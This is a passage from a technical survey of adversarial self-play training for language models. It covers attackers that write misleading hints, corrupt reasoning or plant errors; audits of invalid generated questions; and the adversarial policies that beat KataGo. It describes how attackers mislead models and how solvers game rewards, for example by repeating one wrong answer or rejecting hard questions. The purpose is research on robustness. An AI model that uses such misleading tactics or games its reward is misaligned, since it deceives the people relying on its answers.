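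Averages can also hide a reduction in the range of problems a solver can handle. Chen and colleagues gave the 8B solver many attempts at each question and counted the question as solved if any attempt was right. On four mathematics benchmarks, the INFUSER solver stayed ahead of the untrained model at up to 128 attempts. On BBEH, a set of varied reasoning tasks, it was ahead on the first attempt, but its lead had disappeared by the fourth. Training had made its usual answers more reliable but its reasoning less varied. If unusual problems need unusual approaches, training like this could raise the average score while making the solver worse at those problems.

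A developer could use INFUSER's reward to focus on the tail by choosing the target questions. A random sample of real use would be a poor target because most of its questions would be common ones, which would largely determine the attacker's reward. A target set of only tail questions would avoid this, but someone would first have to find several hundred of them and write correct answers.

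## Reinforcement learning with misleading context around fixed problems

An attacker that writes its own problems must also supply the right answers, and much of the effort in every self-play system described so far goes into catching bad ones. A simpler approach is to start with existing problems whose answers are known and let the attacker write only the text around them, so that it can't win by posing an unanswerable question.

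This works only if the added text doesn't change the answer, unlike the extra $2 from Betty's grandparents near the start of this report. Presenting the text as a hint that may or may not help largely avoids such changes, since bad advice about a problem doesn't alter its facts. Any mistakes in the original answer key remain.

The drawback of fixing the problems is that the attacker can't create new kinds of problem, such as the 819 kinds missing from the developer's benchmark in the running example. It can only find new ways for the solver to go wrong on the kinds already there, so any benefit for the long tail has to come from reasoning that carries over to other problems.

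### How Seirênes works

Seirênes, the system Zhang and colleagues built, uses one model as both attacker and solver, with different prompts for the two roles. Each training problem goes through three stages:

1. The solver answers the problem eight times without a hint.
2. The attacker writes two short hints. Its prompt asks for advice that sounds useful but leads to a believable wrong approach, for instance by trusting symmetry too much or treating a special case as typical.
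3. The solver answers the problem eight times with each hint, and a program checks the answers against the same key as before.

The attacker's reward for a hint is

reward = solve rate without the hint − solve rate with it

Suppose the solver gets a problem right 7 times out of 8 without a hint and 3 times out of 8 with one. The attacker's reward for that hint is 7/8 − 3/8 = 0.5. If the solver gets a problem right only once in 8 attempts without a hint, a hint that makes it fail every time gets a reward of only 0.125. A hint that accidentally helps, raising the solve rate from 1/8 to 4/8, gets −0.375. The attacker therefore gets most of its reward from problems that the solver can usually do but gets wrong when misled, and it can't get a positive reward from a problem the solver never solves.

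This reward resembles the regret reward in PAIRED, with the solver's own clean attempts replacing the second solver. Luck inflates it less than PAIRED's reward, because both terms are averages and a useless hint has an expected reward of zero. Single rewards are still noisy. If the solver makes eight attempts with the hint and eight without, and its true solve rate is one half, a useless hint's reward would typically be about 0.25 above or below zero.

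The attacker's update raises or lowers the probability of each hint in proportion to its reward. The solver trains with GRPO on its clean and hinted attempts as separate groups. In the example, the average size of the advantages is 0.66 in the clean group and 0.97 in the hinted one, so the hinted attempts give a stronger training signal. An effective misleading hint can also make a problem useful for training again once the solver always solves it without a hint. That alone might explain some of the gains, even if the solver learns nothing about resisting bad advice.

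Seirênes mostly stops using a problem once the solver answers it correctly in every clean and hinted attempt. By the end of one run with the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, 52 percent of the 6,853 training problems had reached this point. Zhang and colleagues estimate that dropping them saved about a third of the computation. When they retested the dropped problems without hints, the solver got 98.9 percent of its attempts right, compared with 95.5 percent for problems dropped on the basis of clean attempts alone.

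The trained attacker's hints tend to start with a sensible step and then slip in a bad one. One problem asks for the smallest value of x² + 16y² when 3x + 4y = 10. The hint recommends the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, which is a good idea, but pairs the terms wrongly. That gives a lower bound of 4, which is true but which no x and y can reach. Gemini 3 Flash found the correct answer, 10, without the hint and answered 4 with it. In a problem about flipping coins in a circle, Gemini worked out that one coin ends up heads down, noticed that the hint suggested n, and answered n. (The paper prints the correct answer to this one as 10, apparently by mistake. It is 1.)

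### Gains on problems without hints

Zhang and colleagues mainly wanted to make the solver better at ordinary mathematics, so they tested it without hints. The scores below are averages over seven benchmarks, most of them competition problems. DAPO and Dr.GRPO are variants of GRPO that train only on clean attempts. In this comparison, they had the same training budget as Seirênes.

| Training | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-30B |
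|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.8 | 47.8 | 56.7 |
| DAPO | 17.4 | 52.1 | 60.1 |
| Dr.GRPO | – | 53.7 | – |
| Seirênes | 22.9 | 58.0 | 63.9 |

For Qwen3-4B, ordinary reinforcement learning accounts for 5.9 of the 10.2 points gained. The remaining 4.3 points exceed the advantage that most of the self-play systems in the previous section had over ordinary training. The table doesn't show how much results varied across repeated training runs, but Seirênes scored higher than DAPO on every benchmark for all three models.

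Contamination is unlikely to explain the gains, because two of the competitions, AIME 2026 and HMMT 2026, took place after all three models were released. On AIME 2026, Qwen3-4B's score rose from 56.8 to 70.8, compared with 64.9 for Dr.GRPO. On HMMT 2026, it rose from 31.9 to 39.4, only 2.2 points above Dr.GRPO.

Seirênes makes 24 attempts at each problem, 16 of them with hints, so the gain could come from the extra attempts alone. To check this, Zhang and colleagues gave DAPO 24 attempts per problem without hints and ran both methods for 40 hours on the same hardware. Seirênes improved faster on AIME 2025 and finished with a higher score. This is a good control, though it uses only one benchmark with 30 problems. It also doesn't show whether the hints need to be misleading. Running DAPO on harder problems, chosen so that the solver succeeds about as often as it does with hints, would help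 answer that.

### Evolving hints and fixed hints

Zhang and colleagues tested whether misleading hints written in advance could replace a trained attacker. They trained Qwen3-4B with two fixed sets of hints, one written by the untrained model from the same prompt that Seirênes uses and the other by the much stronger Gemini 3 Flash. Both sets gave better results than training without hints, but neither did as well as the evolving attacker.

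The training records suggest a reason. The researchers measured how far hints lowered the solver's average accuracy at each of 206 training steps, and counted the steps where the drop was more than 5 percentage points:

| Source of hints | First 103 steps | Last 103 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained Qwen3-4B, fixed | 9 | 4 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, fixed | 4 | 1 |
| Evolving attacker | 19 | 21 |

The fixed hints lost their effect as the solver learned to ignore them, while the evolving hints remained effective. The paper describes the evolving attacks as growing stronger, but two extra steps are too few to establish a trend. Gemini's hints were the weakest from the start, so this experiment doesn't show how a strong attacker would do if it could also adapt. Even with the evolving attacker, the average drop was 5 points or less in four steps out of five. Either a minority of problems produced most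 of the training benefit, or the solver benefits from hints that rarely fool it.

The comparison also mixes two differences. The evolving attacker learns, and it writes new hints each time a problem comes up, whereas the fixed hints repeat. A solver could learn to recognise a repeated hint without getting better at spotting bad advice. The comparison lacks a control attacker that is never trained but writes fresh hints throughout, like the untrained attacker in the R-Zero experiments.

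Bao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Robust Multimodal Large Language Models*, made a similar comparison with pictures. Their attacker edits an image while the question and answer stay fixed. An edit could easily change the right answer, so a program compares the regions around the objects in the question before and after, and gives no reward if they differ too much. An acceptable edit earns 0.2, or the full 1 if the solver then answers wrongly twice in a row. These are the accuracies of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that reads images and text:

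| Training | VStar | HRBench-4K |
|---|---|---|
| None | 71.0 | 64.1 |
| Unedited images | 74.8 | 71.8 |
| Best fixed set of distractors | 76.1 | 67.1 |
| Evolving attacker, three rounds | 80.3 | 72.4 |

Training with the evolving attacker scores higher than training with fixed distractors on both VStar and HRBench-4K, but the fixed sets came from other researchers and differ in other ways too. Training on unedited images is the more useful comparison. Over that baseline, the attacker adds 5.5 points on VStar, whose spatial-relations data supplied the original images, but only 0.6 points on HRBench-4K, which supplied none. The VStar score alone would therefore greatly overstate how much the attacker helps with unfamiliar images.

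The results for other models are better. Bao and colleagues trained four of them on the images edited to fool Qwen2.5-VL-7B, and these models scored 1.6 to 4.0 points higher on HRBench-4K than after training on unedited images. The attacker had never adapted to any of the four, so the edited images were useful beyond the model they were made to fool. An attacker may therefore not need to target a particular solver's weaknesses to produce good training data.

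### Distractors and altered problems from other sources

Seirênes trains the solver to distrust one kind of hint, so the solver might learn nothing more general, like the 2017 reading system that learned to ignore the last sentence. Zhang and colleagues therefore tested Qwen3-4B on alterations that their attacker hadn't written.

MATH-Perturb contains problems with simple edits, which preserve the original solution method, and problems with hard edits, which make that method fail. The score rose from 93.9 to 97.4 on simple edits and from 73.9 to 79.1 on hard ones, bringing the average from 83.9 to 88.2. Most of this gain could be general improvement at mathematics. The gap between simple and hard edits only narrowed from 20.0 points to 18.3, and it should have narrowed a lot more if the solver had become much better at noticing when a familiar method no longer fits.

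The other tests measure how much irrelevant text lowers a solver's accuracy. Two of them use a method that Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025) developed in *Adaptive Distraction* because distractors from fixed templates had little effect on the models of the time. For all three tests, Gemini 3 Flash wrote the distractors from prompts unrelated to the training.

| Loss from distractors | Before training | After Seirênes |
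|---|---|---|
| GSMIR (grade-school mathematics) | 2.96 | 3.05 |
| MMLU (many academic subjects) | 9.39 | 4.91 |
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 19.03 | 16.21 |

The MMLU result is the most encouraging, because the loss nearly halved on questions that mostly aren't mathematics. The GSMIR result is disappointing because the training didn't reduce the loss at all, even though the irrelevant sentences in its simple word problems closely resemble the remark about small kiwis. That loss was small to begin with, however, so there was less to gain.

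Zhang and colleagues also left the models trained with DAPO or Dr.GRPO out of these tests. Those models are the control that makes the main results convincing, so ordinary reinforcement learning might have produced some of the same improvements here. The tests did include SAGE, which trains a solver with helpful hints. It scored 86.0 on MATH-Perturb and cut the MMLU loss to 7.54, so a solver can achieve some of the improvement without any attack.

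Seirênes has good evidence of transfer within mathematics, because the seven clean benchmarks don't include the attacker's hints, and the newest competitions among them contain nothing the model could have seen before. This evidence is stronger than that for NanoFlux or VAULT. Outside mathematics, the only evidence is smaller losses on two multiple-choice tests. Those results don't establish higher scores, and no test shows whether the solver improved at law, medicine or planning without distracting context. All the training problems were mathematical, and all three trained models belong to the Qwen family.

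### Recovering from corrupted reasoning

Ignoring an outside hint may be easier for a solver than rejecting a mistake in what looks like its own working. *Learning Robust Reasoning through Guided Adversarial Self-Play* (Li, Tadiparthi and colleagues, 2026) describes a system, GASP, that trains for the second case. GASP starts with problems from MATH that the solver gets right in all four attempts. It takes a correct solution, cuts it off at the start or after a quarter, half or three-quarters, and has the attacker rewrite roughly the next tenth. The attacker, again the same model with a different prompt, must keep the style but make at least one mathematical statement false, such as changing 10 − 1 = 9 to 10 − 1 = 8. The solver then has to continue from there.

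The attacker earns 1 when the solver's final answer is wrong and 0 when it is right. This reward pushes an attacker that writes its own problems toward impossible ones, but it is fairly safe here. The solver has already shown that it can do the problem, and it can always go back and correct the false step.

Another difficulty is that an untrained solver usually follows the error. If it recovers once in a thousand attempts, a group of 64 attempts has only a 6 percent chance of containing a success, and without one GRPO gives the solver nothing to learn from. GASP therefore also shows the model the correct and corrupted versions of the passage and prompts it to write a short repair. The solver then learns to produce that repair from the corrupted version alone.

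The main test corrupts solutions to GSM8K problems, with GPT-5 as the attacker. These are Qwen3-4B's scores on the full test set:

| Training | Correct after corruption |
|---|---|
| None | 8.9 |
| Self-play without repairs | 28.5 |
| GASP with an attacker that never trains | 33.2 |
| GASP with repairs written by GPT-5 | 38.5 |
| GASP with GPT-5 as the attacker | 78.0 |
| GASP | 81.2 |

Training the solver against GPT-5, whose weights didn't change in response to the solver, gave nearly the same result as training it against the trained attacker. The weak fixed attacker may therefore have failed because its errors were poor, not because it didn't adapt to the solver. The trained attacker's 3-point lead over GPT-5 is still respectable, because GPT-5 also wrote the test errors, which should favour the solver that trained against it.

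Which model wrote the repairs mattered even more. GPT-5's repairs were correct, but the small model would have been unlikely to write them itself, and Li and colleagues argue that learning from them takes larger changes to the model. Training on them lowered the small model's accuracy on TruthfulQA, a test of factual questions, while training on its own repairs largely preserved it. In the fine-tuning experiments, too, solutions from a stronger teacher sometimes damaged other skills.

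Some of the gains extend beyond mathematics. Qwen3-4B, trained only on mathematics, improved from 5.1 to 29.8 on a test of finding and explaining the first error in a coding solution. Its score also rose from 19.8 to 94.7 on CommonsenseQA questions with small changes in wording, counting only questions it had reliably solved in their original form.

That second result looks suspicious because CommonsenseQA has five options per question, so the baseline of 19.8 percent is about what guessing would give. It would be strange for a model to fall to chance on lightly edited versions of questions it had just got right four times in a row. The GSM8K results have a similar oddity. Before training, another model, DeepScaleR-1.5B, scored 25.6 percent on edited versions of the questions it could reliably solve but 39.2 percent on edited versions of the full test set, when it should do better on the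 questions it can solve. Until someone explains these baselines, the large gains from them deserve little weight.

Accuracy on ordinary GSM8K problems also rose, from 77.2 to 82.9 percent for Qwen3-4B. There is no comparison with ordinary reinforcement learning, which would need harder problems than these. On this evidence, GASP teaches a model to recover from planted errors. It is unclear how often users need this skill, which would matter when one model continues another's work or a student submits a half-finished solution, but much less when a model works alone.

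### Planting errors for another model to diagnose

In another variant, the problem stays fixed and the attacker writes an entire wrong solution. In *Hide and Seek with LLMs*, Zou, Wei and colleagues train Qwen3-4B both to write such solutions and to diagnose them. The diagnoser receives the solution and the correct answer, and writes a report on what went wrong. A third model, which isn't trained, then tries to correct the solution using the report.

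The rewards combine a main goal with a secondary one:

reward = max(main, 0.05) × (0.6 + 0.4 × secondary)

The attacker's main goal is to produce a wrong final answer in the proper format, and its secondary goal is to make both the diagnosis and the correction fail. Its reward is at most 0.05 for a solution with the right answer. For a wrong one, the reward is about 0.6 if the diagnoser catches the error and the correction works, and nearly 1 if the diagnosis and correction both fail. The diagnoser's main goal is to judge correctly whether the solution is wrong, and its secondary goal is a successful correction.

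Competing against a diagnoser changed the kind of errors the attacker wrote. Without an opponent, it reasoned correctly and then stated a different final answer in 32 percent of cases. When it trained to fool a separate scoring model, 95 percent of its solutions contained obvious giveaways. When it trained against the diagnoser, 93 percent had neither fault. Across five models that tried to diagnose and correct the errors, corrections failed 56 percent of the time for the attacker trained against the diagnoser, 39 percent for the one trained against the scoring model, and 27 percent for the one without an opponent. Training against an opponent seems to discourage these faults, at least when the opponent can recognise them.

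The diagnoser improved as well. Qwen3-4B corrected 42.4 percent of the planted errors using its own untrained diagnoses and 66.2 percent using the trained diagnoser's reports. For GPT-4o, the rate rose from 35.6 to 67.0 percent. But all of these errors came from the attacker that the diagnoser had trained against, on test questions from the same three mathematics datasets as the training problems. The diagnoser was not tested on mistakes that students or other models make naturally.

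The diagnoser's access to the correct answer also limits the result. Knowing that the total should be 190 makes it much easier to find where five kiwis went missing, but a user with a new problem doesn't know the answer. The diagnoser also has an incentive to put the answer in its report, since that would help the third model correct the solution. It can't have done so very effectively, because Qwen3-4B's corrections still failed on nearly half of the MATH problems. Zou and colleagues suggest tutoring as an application, which fits well because a tutor usually has the answers. They didn't test whether a model that learns to diagnose errors this way also solves more problems itself.

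## Audits of generated problems over repeated rounds

When a solver starts missing more of an attacker's problems, the attacker may have become better at finding the solver's weaknesses, or more of the problems may be unanswerable or have wrong answer keys. You can't tell which from the failure rate alone, so somebody has to read the problems.

*R-Diverse* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) includes questions from successive rounds of R-Zero, a self-play system that starts without human-written problems, as examples of growing difficulty. The first number theory question, from the first round, asks for the smallest positive integer n such that n² has exactly twice as many divisors as n. No such number exists, because a square always has an odd number of divisors. The second-round question sets several conditions involving perfect cubes and products of digits, but n = 1 meets all of them. The fifth-round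 question calls n "super-divisible" if a certain function of n leaves a prime remainder when divided by each divisor of n. No number qualifies, because 1 divides every n and dividing by 1 always leaves a remainder of 0. Another first-round question has an answer, but finding it requires counting the divisors of a number with more than 10^600 digits.

### How R-Zero's questions got worse

In *Questioning the Questions*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), two of whom had also worked on R-Zero, sampled 200 of the R-Zero attacker's questions from each of five rounds. They had GPT-5.6-Sol, a much stronger model, judge whether each question was valid. The valid share fell from 76.5 percent in the first round to 39.5 percent in the fifth.

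In round five, only 27.64 percent of the questions that R-Zero's agreement filter kept for training the solver were valid. Invalid questions were about 1.7 times as likely to pass the filter as valid ones.

The filter tends to keep broken questions because it uses disagreement among the solver's answers as a sign of useful difficulty. If a question is valid and the solver can answer it, most attempts give the same answer and the filter drops it as too easy. An ambiguous question can split the attempts between two readings however good the solver is, so the filter keeps it. The filter removes questions whose answers scatter widely, but many broken questions produce only two or three common answers. Li, Huang and colleagues later classified 1,317 invalid questions from R-Zero's training sets. The main faults were contradictory conditions (29 percent), having no solution (27 percent), ambiguity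 (24 percent) and missing information (14 percent).

With 200 questions per round, each percentage has a margin of error of about 7 points, so chance can't explain the 37-point fall. The reliance on one model for all the judgements is a more serious concern. When the team labelled R-Zero questions for training, it counted a question as invalid if GPT-5.6-Sol couldn't judge it reliably. If the audit followed the same rule, it would have counted some hard but valid questions as invalid. That probably accounts for only a small part of the fall, since the attacker was a 4-billion-parameter model.

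To test whether invalid questions hurt the solver, the team built two training sets of 1,273 questions. Both sets share 766 valid questions. The other 507 are invalid questions as the attacker wrote them in one set, and GPT-5.6-Sol's repaired versions in the other. The repairs keep the subject and change the difficulty as little as possible. The two solvers performed about equally well early in training and then diverged. Their final averages over seven mathematics benchmarks were 46.54 with the invalid questions and 49.91 with the repaired ones. The untrained model scores 46.17, so training on the unrepaired set raised the average by only 0.37 points.

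This is good evidence that invalid questions contribute to R-Zero's decline. But a stronger model rewrote 40 percent of the better training set, and its rewriting may have helped in other ways. The comparison also lacks a solver trained on the 766 valid questions alone, which would show whether invalid questions harm the solver or just waste training time.

### What happens without a validity check

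Code allows a cleaner test because a program can check the problems. In *Survive or Collapse*, Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026) trained a model to write short Python programs and predict what they print. A check admitted a program to the training pool only if it ran and gave the same output twice. With the check on, the solver's accuracy rose from about 14 percent to between 67 and 71 percent under every reward they tried, including one based only on whether the solver's answers agreed with each other. Without the check, accuracy fell below 1 percent under every reward, even one based on running the programs.

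Without the check, the pool filled with programs whose output can change from one run to the next, such as those that print an unordered set. No reward could teach the solver to predict these outputs. A reward for agreement made the problem worse, because the solver could get the full reward by giving the same wrong answer every time.

Pu and colleagues then let in a fixed share of the programs that failed the check. The solver's accuracy on the task it was practising was still 65 percent when a fifth of them got in, but only 0.4 percent when two-fifths did. At two-fifths, its average over a broader mix of coding tests was 33 percent, slightly above the 31 percent before training, so a developer watching only that average would have missed the collapse.

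A strict check has limits too. Late in training, fewer than 1 percent of the attacker's proposals entered the pool and the solver stopped improving, so the attacker had largely run out of useful new tasks. The check also doesn't work for word problems, because a program can't run them twice to see whether they make sense.

### The same few questions

R-Zero's questions also became repetitive. Li, Huang and colleagues had GPT-5.6-Sol sort 200 filtered questions from round five into types. Questions counted as the same type if they shared a distinctive set-up and asked for the same kind of result, even if their wording and numbers differed. Three types made up 59.5 percent of the sample.

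R-Zero's repetition penalty, which groups questions by shared wording, split the largest question type into 22 clusters. Suppose one type makes up 30 percent of a batch. If the penalty put all of those questions in one cluster, each would lose 0.3 from a reward of at most 1. With 22 equal clusters, each loses less than 0.014, so the attacker has almost no incentive to stop generating that type.

In a second count, the five largest types made up 17 percent of the questions the solver trained on in round one and 69 percent in round five. This concentration hurts coverage of the long tail as much as the broken questions do. In the running example, 1,000 questions from an ideal attacker would reach about 578 of the missing kinds, and 1,000 random ones about 148. An attacker that drew 69 percent of its questions from five kinds would reach about 263. If, in addition, only 27.64 percent of its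 questions were valid, it would reach about 86 with usable questions, and the developer would do better to sample at random. Even this estimate favors the attacker, because it assumes that the remaining questions spread evenly over the missing kinds.

Writing questions from documents, as SPICE does, doesn't prevent repetition. *CasePlay* (2026) tested SPICE on medical case reports. Coverage of the source material soon levelled off at about 33 percent because the attacker model kept generating questions about the most obvious clues. Specifying which clinical detail the attacker should target raised coverage to 42 percent.

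*CasePlay* also shows that questions of the right difficulty can still be poor. Of the SPICE questions that the solver answered correctly half the time, 31.3 percent scored 0.6 or lower on a rubric for reasoning depth, use of several clues and quality of the answer options. Training on a random selection of these questions raised the solver's average on seven benchmarks from 63.1 to 63.5, while training on the better-rated ones raised it to 64.3. The difference is small, and the rubric has no separate score for medical correctness.

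An attacker can still make problems harder simply by making them longer, even when the judge is exact. In Lai and colleagues' experiment with integrals, where a program checks every answer, the average valid problem grew from 24 to 44 symbols and operations over three rounds, while nesting depth rose only from 6.2 to 7.2 levels.

### R-Quest's two checks

Li, Huang and colleagues built R-Quest to fix both faults. It keeps R-Zero's basic loop but adds checks for validity and novelty.

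Before self-play starts, the solver learns to answer "INVALID" when a question is broken. It trains on 1,943 questions from R-Zero's training sets. GPT-5.6-Sol judged 802 of them valid and 1,141 invalid, and supplied reference answers for the valid ones. The solver gets a reward of 1 for a right answer or a correct rejection, -0.5 for rejecting a valid question, and 0 for other wrong answers. During self-play, it checks each new question nine times. If more than half of the responses are "INVALID", the attacker gets a negative reward and the solver doesn't train on the question.

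For novelty, a frozen copy of the original model compares each question with K others picked at random from the same batch. If it considers any of them the same type, the attacker earns nothing for that question. When a share p of the batch is of the same type, the chance of passing is roughly

(1 − p)^K

R-Quest uses K = 8 comparisons per question. If a type makes up 1 percent of the batch, a question of that type passes 92 percent of the time. At 10 percent it passes 43 percent of the time, and at 30 percent only 6 percent, so the expected reward falls sharply for common types and only slightly for rare ones. Eight comparisons per question also take far less computation than comparing all pairs, which would require about two million comparisons for a batch of 2,048.

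After ten rounds, R-Quest's solver averaged 51.92 on the seven mathematics benchmarks, 5.75 points above the base model. R-Zero's solver peaked at 49.10 in round three and ended at 34.60, 11.57 points below the base model. R-Quest also collapsed in the later rounds without its validity check, but without its novelty check it declined only mildly and stayed above the base model. Most of R-Quest's improvement came in the first five rounds, when its best score was 51.64. The later rounds mainly show that it can continue training without getting worse.

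With K = 16, the questions were more varied, but the solver did worse in mathematics. The five largest types made up 16.8 percent of the questions in round four instead of 30.0 percent. Li, Huang and colleagues suggest that the stricter check also blocked harder versions of familiar questions. If so, an attacker may have to generate fewer hard versions of each type to cover more of the tail.

R-Quest doesn't use a stronger model during self-play, but it depends on one beforehand. GPT-5.6-Sol's labels and answers also make up a tenth of the solver's training data in every round. The published comparisons don't include a version of R-Zero given the same 802 reference answers, so these answers could explain part of R-Quest's stability. GPT-5.6-Sol also judged the final questions, rating 94.5 to 97.5 percent of them valid from round four on. The attacker learned from GPT-5.6-Sol's labels and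 answers through the solver, so its questions should be expected to get high ratings from that model, a problem the benchmark results don't have.

For the long tail, the solver's mistakes as a judge are more worrying. On 297 held-out questions, the round-ten solver rejected 86 percent of the invalid ones, but the published scores imply that it accepted only about 60 percent of the valid ones. (This test used one response per question, and a majority of nine may do better.) The reward encourages such mistakes. Suppose the solver thinks a question is valid with probability v, and would answer it correctly with probability c if it is. Its expected rewards are

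answering: cv
rejecting: (1 − v) − 0.5v = 1 − 1.5v

If the solver cannot answer a question, c is 0 and rejecting it earns a higher expected reward unless v is above two-thirds. The solver will most often have an incentive to reject hard, unfamiliar questions, so the attacker learns to stop writing them.

### Remembering earlier rounds

R-Quest compares questions only within a batch, so its attacker can reuse question types from earlier rounds. R-Diverse, by Li, He and colleagues, stores earlier questions and penalises the attacker for writing similar ones.

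It also compares solutions instead of wording. A coding model turns each question into a short program with neutral variable names, and a second model computes an embedding of the program. A puzzle about the heads and legs of chickens and rabbits then has a similar embedding to one about the wheels of cars and motorcycles. Distances between these embeddings come closer to measuring differences in solution steps than the text-based distances discussed earlier.

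Li, He and colleagues had GPT-4o judge whether new questions duplicated earlier ones. For R-Zero, the share of duplicates rose from 71 to 84 percent over the rounds, while for R-Diverse it fell from 59 to 53 percent. These figures are high partly because GPT-4o was told to count questions with the same core method as duplicates, and to lean toward treating unclear cases as duplicates.

In the same paper, the 4-billion-parameter solver's average score on mathematics benchmarks rises in each of five rounds, from 42.58 to 52.59. The rise looks this steady partly because of one noisy benchmark, AIME 2025. Between rounds two and four, the AIME 2025 score jumps from 2.19 to 16.04, while the average of the other six benchmarks falls slightly, from 58.1 to 57.6.

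*OCNR*, another 2026 method, trains a detector on the solver's internal representations to recognise questions like those the solver has already practised, and penalises the attacker for producing them. The penalty favours questions that are new to the solver, which is arguably what matters for training.

Neither method checks whether a question is valid. R-Diverse instructs its coding model to guess the intended meaning of a flawed question and write a program for that meaning. The "super-divisible" question would be new to any solver, so a novelty reward alone would favour it.

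Li, Huang and colleagues implemented both methods themselves and compared them on the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. These are averages over each group of benchmarks, from each method's best round out of five:

| Training | Mathematics | Coding | General reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.17 | 58.79 | 28.79 |
| R-Zero | 49.10 | 59.27 | 31.21 |
| *OCNR* | 49.57 | 60.28 | 31.56 |
| R-Diverse | 49.82 | 60.50 | 31.76 |
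| R-Quest | 51.64 | 62.69 | 32.75 |

R-Diverse's lead over R-Zero in mathematics is 0.7 points here, compared with 3.5 in its own paper. A rival team's version of R-Diverse may perform worse than the original, but the gap is a good reason to distrust single comparisons. All the attackers wrote only mathematics problems, so the coding and general scores measure transfer. R-Quest's 3.9-point gain in coding is the most encouraging result in the table. Picking the best round by its test score somewhat inflates every method's results.

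### Wrong answers to valid questions

By round ten, the valid share of R-Zero's questions had recovered to 49 percent, yet its solver was doing worse than ever, so invalid questions can't be the whole reason for its collapse. The labels were also a problem, because the majority answers that R-Zero uses as labels were right for only 2.06 percent of the valid questions, compared with 54.69 percent for R-Quest (counting missing answers as wrong). Only about one in a hundred of R-Zero's questions was therefore both valid and correctly labelled.

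Voting also can't correctly label valid problems that the solver always gets wrong. These made up 4.6 percent of the problems Lai and colleagues' attacker generated in the first round and 8.7 percent in the third.

*On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning* (Qi, Baby and colleagues, 2026) measures how much harm bad labels do on their own by keeping the questions fixed. It uses logic puzzles in which knights always tell the truth, knaves always lie, and the solver has to work out who is which. A program, rather than an attacker, generates each puzzle with a known solution, so every puzzle is valid.

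The solver, Google's Gemma 3 4B, answers each puzzle several times and then judges its own answers. Training by direct preference optimisation, the method ReverseGen uses for its attacker, makes the answers it judged correct more likely. In the comparison runs, the true solutions decide which answers are correct. The model scored 31.0 percent before training, and afterwards it scored:

| Labels | Puzzles with 2–3 people | Then also puzzles with 4–5 people |
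|---|---|---|
| The solver's own | 40.7 | 44.8 |
| True | 46.6 | 53.3 |

No self-labelling method got the 4B model above 44.8 percent. Training on its own labels clearly helped, but training on true labels helped a good deal more, and the gap grew from 5.9 to 8.5 points when training moved on to harder puzzles. The model reached 53.3 percent with its own labels on the easy puzzles and true labels on the harder ones. A developer with a limited budget for checking answers should probably spend it on the hard problems.

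The 12-billion-parameter version rose from 47.5 to 52.8 percent when it criticised and revised its answers before training on them, nearly matching the 53.6 percent it reached with true labels. True labels added only 6 points here, so there was less of a gap to close, and Qi and colleagues didn't combine them with revision. Still, a stronger solver may well need less outside help with its labels.

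Training a solver on its own labels seems mostly to make it more reliable on problems it could already solve. Qi and colleagues report that first-attempt accuracy improved, but the share of puzzles solved at least once in 32 attempts hardly changed. This is discouraging for long-tail failures, where the goal is to fix problems the solver never gets right.

### Cues that come with a batch

A model can learn something unintended from valid, varied and correctly labelled problems if they all look alike. *Chunky Post-Training* (Murray, Qi et al., 2026) examines this in Tülu 3, an open model with public training data. The data include about 250 questions with false premises, such as when James Watt invented the airplane, where the right response is that he didn't. The trained model also denied that Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod. It had learned to reject questions of that form, whether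 or not the premise was true.

Those 250 examples were only a tiny part of a dataset of about 940,000, but they were distinctive. False rejections became less common when Murray and colleagues trained models with fewer of these examples or added questions of the same form with true premises.

LaTeX, a typesetting language, acted as a similar cue in mathematics. Many problems in one of Tülu 3's training sets use it, and most solutions call a symbolic algebra program. The finished model can't run that program, so it sometimes makes up the output. Adding LaTeX to ordinary problems, without changing their meaning, increased this behaviour by half and lowered accuracy. Murray and colleagues trace the behaviour to the fine-tuning data, and it persisted after later reinforcement learning on mathematics.

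An attacker's problems usually come from one model and one prompt, so they can share the same patterns. If every problem about fruit includes an irrelevant remark about size, the solver may learn to ignore sizes even when they matter. NanoFlux has 200 questions per subject, about as many as Tülu 3's false-premise questions. The remedy is to include problems that look the same but need the opposite response, such as a kiwi problem that asks only for the large ones.

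In R-Quest's initial training set, 59 percent of the questions have "INVALID" as the right answer, and all of them are in R-Zero's style. The solver could partly be learning that questions with invented definitions are broken, which would help explain why it rejects so many valid ones. A developer could test this by rewriting ordinary textbook problems in R-Zero's style and counting how many more of them the solver rejects.

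## New attacks on systems already trained against attacks

Even when the training problems are valid, varied and correctly labelled, a developer doesn't know how many of the solver's weaknesses the attacker missed. The developer can check by freezing the trained solver and having a new attacker search for failures. If failures are still easy to find, the training fixed particular weaknesses but left much of the tail uncovered.

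Testing a system already trained against attacks requires a new attacker, or at least one that can adapt. Jia and Liang's retrained reading system resisted the original attack much better than a slightly altered one, so repeating the original would have made the problem look mostly solved. *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* (2026) reports tests of six trained defences for reinforcement-learning agents against 432 attackers that used the same method with different settings. Settings that worked against one defence often failed against others. A low attack success rate is therefore weak evidence of robustness unless someone has tuned the attacker against that defence.

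Some of the most thorough tests of this kind come from the board game Go. The rules determine who won, so a loss can't result from an invalid problem or a wrong answer key.

### A blind spot in superhuman Go programs

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid. Connected stones of one colour form a group, and the empty points next to the group are its *liberties*. A player captures a group by filling its last liberty. KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, learned by playing against itself. It uses a neural network to suggest moves and estimate the chance of winning, then searches ahead. *Visits* per move measure the amount of search, and about 64 are enough for superhuman play.

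Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an attacker on games against a frozen copy of KataGo. The attacker could query KataGo's network to predict its moves but could not see the weights. It won 99.9 percent of its games against KataGo without search, by getting KataGo to pass and end the game while behind on points. The researchers blocked this trick with a hand-written rule, and the attacker then lost all 1,000 test games. But when they trained a new attacker against the patched program, it found a different weakness. The new attacker won 97 percent of games when KataGo searched 4,096 visits per move and 72 percent at ten million, even though human amateurs can beat it.

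According to the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, the second attack starts with the attacker forming a small group. KataGo surrounds it with a ring of stones, and the attacker then surrounds the ring. An amateur would save the ring by capturing the small group inside it. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at over 99 percent for most of the game, and often doesn't detect its mistake until one move before it loses the ring.

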